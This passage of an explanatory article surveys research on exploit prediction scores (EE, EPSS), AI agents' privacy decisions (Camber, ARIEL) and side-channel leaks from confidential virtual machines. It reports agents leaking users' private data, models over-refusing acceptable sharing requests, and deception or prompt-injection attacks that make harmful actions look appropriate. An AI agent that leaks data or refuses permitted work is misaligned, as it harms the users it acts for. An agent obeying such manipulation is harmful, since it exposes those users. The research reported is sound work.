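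To test the correction, the team hid all the exploits for one feature at a time during training. With intact labels, precision was 83% at 80% recall. Hiding the exploits for cross-site scripting, a common type of website flaw, cut precision to 58%, and the correction raised it to 75%. For SQL injection, an attack on databases, precision fell to 61%, and the correction raised it to 81%. Hiding the exploits for any of the other six features had little effect, probably because the remaining features made up for the bad labels. An existing correction that assumes the same error rate for every "not exploited" label didn't help with cross-site scripting or SQL injection, even when the team gave it the true rate.

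To use the new method, someone must know which features are suspect and estimate *q*. The team estimated it from at most 51 correctly labelled vulnerabilities per feature. They did not use the correction in the main comparison, so the 86% comes from the usual loss. Nobody knows how many of the real labels are wrong, so it is unknown how much the correction would improve EE in practice.

### How soon the score becomes useful

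EE improves quickly after disclosure. On the first day, an average unexploited vulnerability outranks 44% of the exploited ones. Ten days later it outranks 14%, and EE improves little after that.

One of the paper's case studies uses a list of 16 critical vulnerabilities that the security company FireEye published in December 2020, after thieves had stolen its exploits for them. The dataset contained 15 of these. On the day before FireEye published the list, an average of 4% of the unexploited vulnerabilities disclosed around the same time as each of the 15 had higher EE scores, compared with 51% for CVSS scores. But most of the 15 had been public for over a year by then. The EE average was 31% on the day each vulnerability was disclosed and 22% a month later.

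One of them, CVE-2019-0604, had an EE score of only 0.03 until a detailed write-up raised it to 0.22 on day 87, one day after the first known exploit appeared. Another write-up raised the score to 0.78 on day 352. For this flaw, EE mostly reflected what experts had already worked out.

Another test suggests that EE has some ability to predict future exploits. Among 924 vulnerabilities with known exploit dates, EE scores from the day of disclosure partly separated those that would have exploits within weeks from those that would have them later. EE achieved at least 0.68 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while CVSS fell below 0.5.

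Suciu and colleagues also tested EE in a simulated conflict between a government whose exploit had been stolen and a hacker who might obtain it. The government lost 10% less when it estimated the hacker's abilities with EE instead of CVSS. Although EE was built for deciding what to patch, it also led the government to attack sooner, because a high score meant that the hacker probably had an exploit already and there was less reason to hold back.

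### EPSS and actual attacks

EPSS, the daily forecast of attacks, comes from a group at FIRST, an international association of security response teams. The first version used 16 features, was simple enough to fit in a spreadsheet, and predicted attacks in the year after a vulnerability was published. Users objected that they planned their patching month by month, so the second version predicted attacks over the next 30 days and was updated daily.

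Jacobs and colleagues, including Suciu, describe the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise supplied 6.4 million records of attempted attacks from their sensors, covering 12,243 vulnerabilities. An attempt counts even if it fails or its target doesn't have the flaw. The model is a series of decision trees, with each new tree trained to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. Its 1,477 features include the vendor, the type of flaw, mentions on Twitter and whether exploit code exists.

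The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.429 in version 2 to 0.779 in version 3. The table compares simple patching rules tested against attacks in December 2022. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list.

| What a company patches | Share of all vulnerabilities | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
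| Everything on the KEV list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Everything in Metasploit | about 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |
| EPSS version 2, score of 0.16 or more | 4.0% | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| EPSS version 3, score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

EPSS and EE predict different things, so these results don't show that either is better. For example, a flaw in an abandoned program may have a working exploit that nobody uses. Such a flaw should get a high EE score and a low EPSS score.

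The sensors also limit what EPSS can learn. They are mostly placed where company networks connect to the internet, and they detect only attacks for which someone has written a signature. They are poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment, and they can't distinguish researchers from criminals.

Attackers could try to manipulate the score through GitHub or Twitter, or exploit low-scoring flaws that defenders neglect. Jacobs and colleagues knew of no such cases and left the question to later research. They argue that drawing on many separate sources limits an attacker's influence. Suciu's results on limited leverage support that argument, but the paper doesn't test it on EPSS.

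EPSS is now in its fifth version, which Empirical Security announced for 15 June 2026 in *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The company produces the scores, which cover more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. In an evaluation on data from 4 May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025. Version 3's 0.779 came from different data, so it doesn't mean the older model was better.

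### Adoption and criticism

More than 120 security vendors have built EPSS into their products, according to CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026). The article quotes Empirical Security executives Michael Roytman and Ed Bellis and doesn't mention Suciu. It was prompted by advice from the AI company Anthropic, which had warned that AI models would soon uncover vast numbers of flaws. In *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), Anthropic tells companies to patch everything on the KEV list immediately and then "Use EPSS to prioritize the rest."

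That order partly answers one objection to EPSS, that it can give low scores to flaws attackers are already known to have exploited. A low score may be a correct forecast. In the December 2022 test, nearly half of the flaws on the KEV list had no recorded attack in the following 30 days. A low score may also mean that the sensors missed the attacks. EPSS can't distinguish these cases, so a company shouldn't use a low score to overrule direct evidence of exploitation.

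Bellis pointed out another advantage: a machine can score every vulnerability, whereas the US government's vulnerability database has cut back the human analysis behind its CVSS scores. But version 3 of EPSS took about 1,300 of its 1,477 features from the same database. If version 5 still relies on it heavily, the cuts could make EPSS's forecasts worse too.

Ramy Houssaini of the internet company Cloudflare told CSO Online that EPSS is "fundamentally outdated" because it relies on 30 days of old data while AI has cut the time to an exploit to minutes. The 30 days are actually the period EPSS forecasts, and the model learns from a longer history. His concern about speed has more support. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox security patches and wrote eight exploits for flaws in an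 operating system's core, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. A score that changes once a day could miss the whole interval between a patch and the first attack. Anthropic recommends patching internet-facing programs within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

Speed is a bigger problem for EE, which needs about ten days of published information to approach its best performance. It would also adapt slowly to changes in attackers' abilities, because its training leaves out the most recent year of vulnerabilities to give exploits time to appear. If AI can eventually write a functional exploit for almost any flaw, nearly every vulnerability should get a high EE score, and the score will no longer help people choose which flaws to fix first. A forecast of actual attacks could remain useful for longer if attackers still concentrate on some flaws and ignore others.

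## Privacy decisions by AI agents and leaks from protected machines

Since moving to Google, Suciu has worked on how AI agents should decide what personal information to share when they act for someone. For example, a restaurant might ask for the user's phone number to confirm a booking, and the agent has to decide whether to give it. If the agent shares too much, it exposes the user, but if it shares too little, it can't finish the task. Asking the user every time isn't a good solution either, because people tend to tire of constant permission requests and approve too much.

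AI agents already make mistakes about what to keep private. Michael and Roesner (2026) cite a Guardian report in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, leading a buyer to go to his house. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which they had to share some information and withhold the rest. According to the blog post *Computer-Use Agents Overshare by Default*, 11 of the 15 agents leaked private information in more than half of the scenarios, although nobody was trying to trick them.

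### Contextual integrity

Suciu's papers on this problem build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. It holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness loses no privacy, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by telling the patient's employer.

Five parameters describe each flow. The table applies them to two requests from Suciu's papers.

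| Parameter | An insurance agent's message | Opening a bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Insurance information | Part of a Social Security number |
| Data subject (whom the data are about) | The insurance agent's clients | The user |
| Data sender | The insurance agent | The user's AI agent |
| Data recipient | A coworker | A bank |
| Transmission principle (the purpose or condition) | Reply to a direct message on Slack | To open an account |

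Changing one parameter can change whether the flow is proper.

### Camber and missing context

In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (2025), Ren Yi, Suciu and colleagues studied why language models misjudge such requests. Yi and Suciu contributed equally as first authors. One example is the insurance message, which their dataset labels as improper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it, reasoning that Slack messages between coworkers are generally secure enough for client details, assuming the company follows standard security practices. The model was making a plausible guess, because the request doesn't mention the company's security, whether the coworker needs the information or whether the clients agreed.

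The team started from two existing datasets, PrivacyLens with 493 requests and ConfAIde with 270. A model should refuse all of these requests, so one that refused everything would get a perfect score. The team therefore changed some details of each request to create an acceptable counterpart. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Precision here is the share of a model's approvals that were right, and recall is the share of acceptable requests that it approved.

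The models were too cautious, with precision of 86–92% but recall of only 63–76% on the extended PrivacyLens data. They were also sensitive to wording. When the team added a reminder to consider privacy norms, Gemini's recall fell from 69% to 41%, while its precision rose by only five points. Telling the models to share as much as possible while respecting privacy raised recall in only two of the six combinations of model and dataset.

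To find out what was missing from the requests, the team had a model explain its decisions. Two researchers read a sample of the explanations and sorted the assumptions in them into nine types, such as whether the data are sensitive, whether the channel is suitable and whether the data subject has consented. Their framework, Camber, adds to each request a detail that settles one of these points. For the insurance message, it could add that the clients did not agree to the sharing.

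Information about consent helped most. On the extended PrivacyLens data, it raised Gemini's precision from 86.5% to 99.8% and its recall from 69.0% to 91.3%. Neutral details, such as an alumnus's award for environmental work, made little difference on average. The nine types had only a small advantage over the five parameters of contextual integrity. The best type, consent, gave Gemini an F1 score of 95.3%, and the best parameter, the transmission principle, gave 94.0%.

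These gains are probably closer to an upper limit than to what a working agent would achieve. Gemini wrote the added details after the team gave it the right answer and told it to make improper requests look more improper and acceptable ones more acceptable. The team also told it to avoid words like "sensitive" that would give the answer away, but a statement that the clients refused consent comes close to doing that anyway. The experiment therefore shows how well a model decides once it has a true and relevant clarification. In real use, the agent might ask the wrong question, or the user might not know the answer. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that Camber offers no way of getting clarifications from users.

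It's also unclear how an agent would know what to ask. In 120 examples the researchers labelled by hand, clarifying an assumption in the model's explanation helped about as much as clarifying a different one. Looking at many explanations together was useful for finding common gaps, but a single explanation was a poor guide to what the model needed to know.

### ARIEL and the user's earlier decisions

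Some people are happy to give a restaurant their phone number and others aren't, but Camber treats each request as having one right answer for everybody. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) tried to use a user's earlier decisions to infer what that user would want. Suciu is the third of the paper's six authors.

A language model that guesses a user's privacy decisions from earlier ones may treat different cases as alike. In one test, a user had let close friends and parents look up contact details, and Gemini extended that permission to housemates. The team's system, ARIEL, uses the model for a narrower task and makes the decision with a fixed rule.

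First, the model builds rankings for each user, which the paper calls ontologies. It ranks types of data from least to most sensitive, senders from most to least authorised, recipients from most to least trusted, and purposes and conditions from most to least protective. It does not rank data subjects, since the subject is always the user. For one user, the data ranking had six levels, from public information to medical records. Where the user's history has no evidence, the model uses general norms.

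When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier requests that differ from it in at most one parameter. The model places the two differing values in the ranking. Write *R*′ for the earlier request and *R* for the new one, and let *R*′ ≤ *R* mean that *R*′ ranks no higher than *R*. The rule is then:

- If the user refused *R*′ and *R*′ ≤ *R*, refuse *R*.
- If the user approved *R*′ and *R* ≤ *R*′, approve *R*.

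Suppose the user once gave a bank their full Social Security number to open an account, and the same bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose. Part of the number is less sensitive than all of it, so the earlier approval also covers this request. If the user had instead refused to share part of the number, that would imply they would also refuse to share all of it, but approving a partial number would leave open whether they would share the full one.

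If several earlier decisions apply and they conflict, ARIEL follows the majority. If they are tied, or if none applies, it passes the request to the user. The user can trace each automatic decision back to the earlier ones it was based on.

The team tested ARIEL on two surveys in which people had judged many data-sharing scenarios, one about smart-home assistants and one about student records. For each of 802 people, they used 60 answers as the history and 10 as new requests. The headline result is for GPT-5 on student records, where the F1 score for approvals was 74.4% when GPT-5 read the history and could answer "undetermined", and 84.8% with ARIEL. This cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 40.6%, from 25.6 to 15.2 points.

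However, the two scores cover different requests. ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests and left the other 47% to the user, while GPT-5 alone decided 2,961. On the 1,603 requests that ARIEL decided, GPT-5 scored 82.0% by reading the history without the option of abstaining, and ARIEL's error was about 16% lower. Most of ARIEL's advantage therefore comes from recognising which requests to leave to the user. GPT-5 scored only 65.3% on those requests, so leaving them to the user is useful. But an agent that interrupts its user for nearly half of all requests does little to prevent fatigue. On the smart-home survey, ARIEL left about 24% of requests to the user.

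ARIEL's performance also dropped less when the history was short. In a smart-home test with Gemini, reducing the history from 60 decisions to 20 lowered the F1 score for approvals by 3.4 points for ARIEL and 8.8 points for the model alone. With the shorter history, though, ARIEL decided far fewer requests, because fewer earlier ones were similar enough.

The team examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes. Ten came from faulty rankings, often because a recipient such as a housemate appeared only once or twice in the history. Another five came from people who contradicted themselves. One person objected to sharing bank details for making transactions but accepted sharing them for no stated purpose. ARIEL also can't detect when a user's preferences change. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems for setting agents' permissions and criticise some for similarly assuming that one decision holds in all future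 circumstances.

### Dishonest requests

Both papers assume that nobody is trying to deceive the agent. They state this assumption, as the FAIL model would require, but it leaves the most obvious attack untested. A fraudster could pose as the bank or falsely claim that the clients had consented, and consent was the detail that helped Gemini most in the Camber experiments.

Flemings and colleagues leave this problem to other parts of the system, which would check who is making the request. They also point out that ARIEL reads only five short fields, which gives an attacker less room for manipulation. But a recipient with a verified identity can still lie about its purpose. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that attacks which make a harmful action look appropriate are an especially hard problem. A related design by Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, a co-author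 of Camber, does address manipulated agents, by checking an agent's planned actions against the user's intent and plain-language rules. It is now part of a Google Cloud product, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

Honest requests can cause leaks too. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes that an agent may withhold a fact but share enough context for the recipient to work it out. The paper's agent tries to predict such consequences before it acts, whereas Camber and ARIEL consider one piece of data at a time.

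### Society's norms and the critics

The 2026 manuscript *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* applies contextual integrity to everything an agent does, including actions that don't involve sharing data, and lists open research problems. According to the abstract published by Google Research, agents should follow society's norms because highly capable autonomous agents challenge accepted principles for building secure and private systems. Michael and Roesner's reference to the manuscript lists 66 authors, including Nissenbaum, which is more than Google's own page lists.

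ARIEL's results complicate that position, because general norms were a poor guide to what individuals wanted. Models given neither a user's history nor a list of norms had F1 scores of 27% to 49% for approvals on the smart-home survey. Flemings and colleagues still consider norms crucial in many situations. One way to combine the two approaches would be to follow personal preferences within limits set by norms. Norms matter most when the data are about someone else. An insurance agent's relaxed attitude to privacy shouldn't determine how clients' data are handled, and ARIEL doesn't deal with such cases.

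Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models applies Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity inadequately. In the theory, a context is a whole sphere of social life, such as medicine or education, with its own roles, values and purposes, but researchers often use the word for the details of a single task. Some also treat laws as norms, although photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. And they leave out the theory's final step, which examines who gains and loses from a new flow of information and whether breaking an existing norm would be justified.

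Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise the papers behind both of Camber's datasets. They object that the ConfAIde paper measures leaks of private information and that the PrivacyLens paper confuses privacy with compliance. Yi and colleagues added acceptable requests, which partly answers the complaint that such benchmarks treat privacy as secrecy. They also tested several phrasings of each question, another practice that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend. But Camber keeps the original labels for improper requests and doesn't examine whether the norms behind them are legitimate. Shvartzshnaider is also an author of the 2026 manuscript, so he objects to how researchers have used the theory, not to using it for agents.

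Agents may also learn the wrong norms from each other. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents that saw others disclose sensitive information became more likely to treat such information as shareable.

### SNPeek and confidential virtual machines

Even if an agent is right to share data with a service, the service's computer may leak it. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit, originally named FARFETCH'D, for measuring one kind of leak. Suciu is listed last of the seven authors, but all the names after Zhang's are in alphabetical order.

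A company that rents out computers can normally read their memory. A confidential virtual machine is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, and users can check which program is running before they send it data. But the company's software still manages the hardware and can observe which parts of memory the program uses and when. Intel, AMD and ARM exclude several such indirect clues, called side channels, from their security guarantees, leaving programmers to deal with them.

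SNPeek records side-channel traces on AMD machines while a program processes known data, then trains classifiers to tell from the traces what the data were. It measures how much the traces improve an attacker's guess. Suppose someone visited one of two equally likely websites. Without the traces, an attacker guesses correctly half the time. If *p* is the share of correct guesses with the traces, then

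normalised advantage = (*p* − 0.5) ÷ 0.5

An advantage of 0 means that the traces didn't help the attacker, and 1 means that the attacker is always right. An attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

The team tested three kinds of program. The first, from Google's Project Oak, is meant to let someone look up a record without the operator learning which one, but the traces differed between records. The team then tried two protections. One scans the whole database for every request, and the other, a method from the messaging app Signal, disguises memory use. Against a classifier that saw only which blocks of memory the program used, both cut the advantage to 0.03. But on the AMD machines the operator can also see when encrypted memory changes. With that information, the advantage was 0.80 against the full scan and 0.32 against Signal's method. Signal designed its method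 for Intel hardware that doesn't have the same side channel, so this result doesn't reveal a flaw in Signal's own service.

The second kind of program finds common entries in many people's data. Google uses one to discover new words that people type on its Gboard keyboard. The program adds random noise to its results to hide each person's contribution, a technique called differential privacy. However, its memory use can still depend on that contribution. In a simplified version, an attacker could always tell which of two web addresses a person had submitted.

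As a remedy, the team added a random number of dummy entries, so that the amount of work reveals less about any one person. The strength of this protection depends on two small numbers, ε and δ, and smaller values mean more privacy. If everything the attacker observes has this protection, the attacker's chance of being right exceeds one half by at most

(*e*^ε − 1)/4 + δ/2

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the attacker would be right at most 52.6% of the time. This takes about 200 dummy entries on average, a small addition to a collection from 10,000 people. The remedy worked well for the stage that adds noise and removes rare entries, but failed for the earlier counting stage, where finer patterns of memory use still revealed the data.

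The third kind of program runs an outside company's code on private data, as in Google's Privacy Sandbox for advertising. If the code's author colludes with the machine's operator, the code can signal data to the operator through its memory use. In the team's test, the code sent 497 kilobits per second without errors.

All of these results assume an operator willing to attack its own users, and some also assume it can insert fake participants. Sending users' data through an independent gateway would make it harder to target a chosen person. AMD plans to hide changes in encrypted memory on newer processors, but the manufacturers' guarantees still do not cover leaks through memory blocks and caches. Zhang and colleagues notified the maintainers of the three Google projects, who acknowledged the problem and said they were working on stronger protections.
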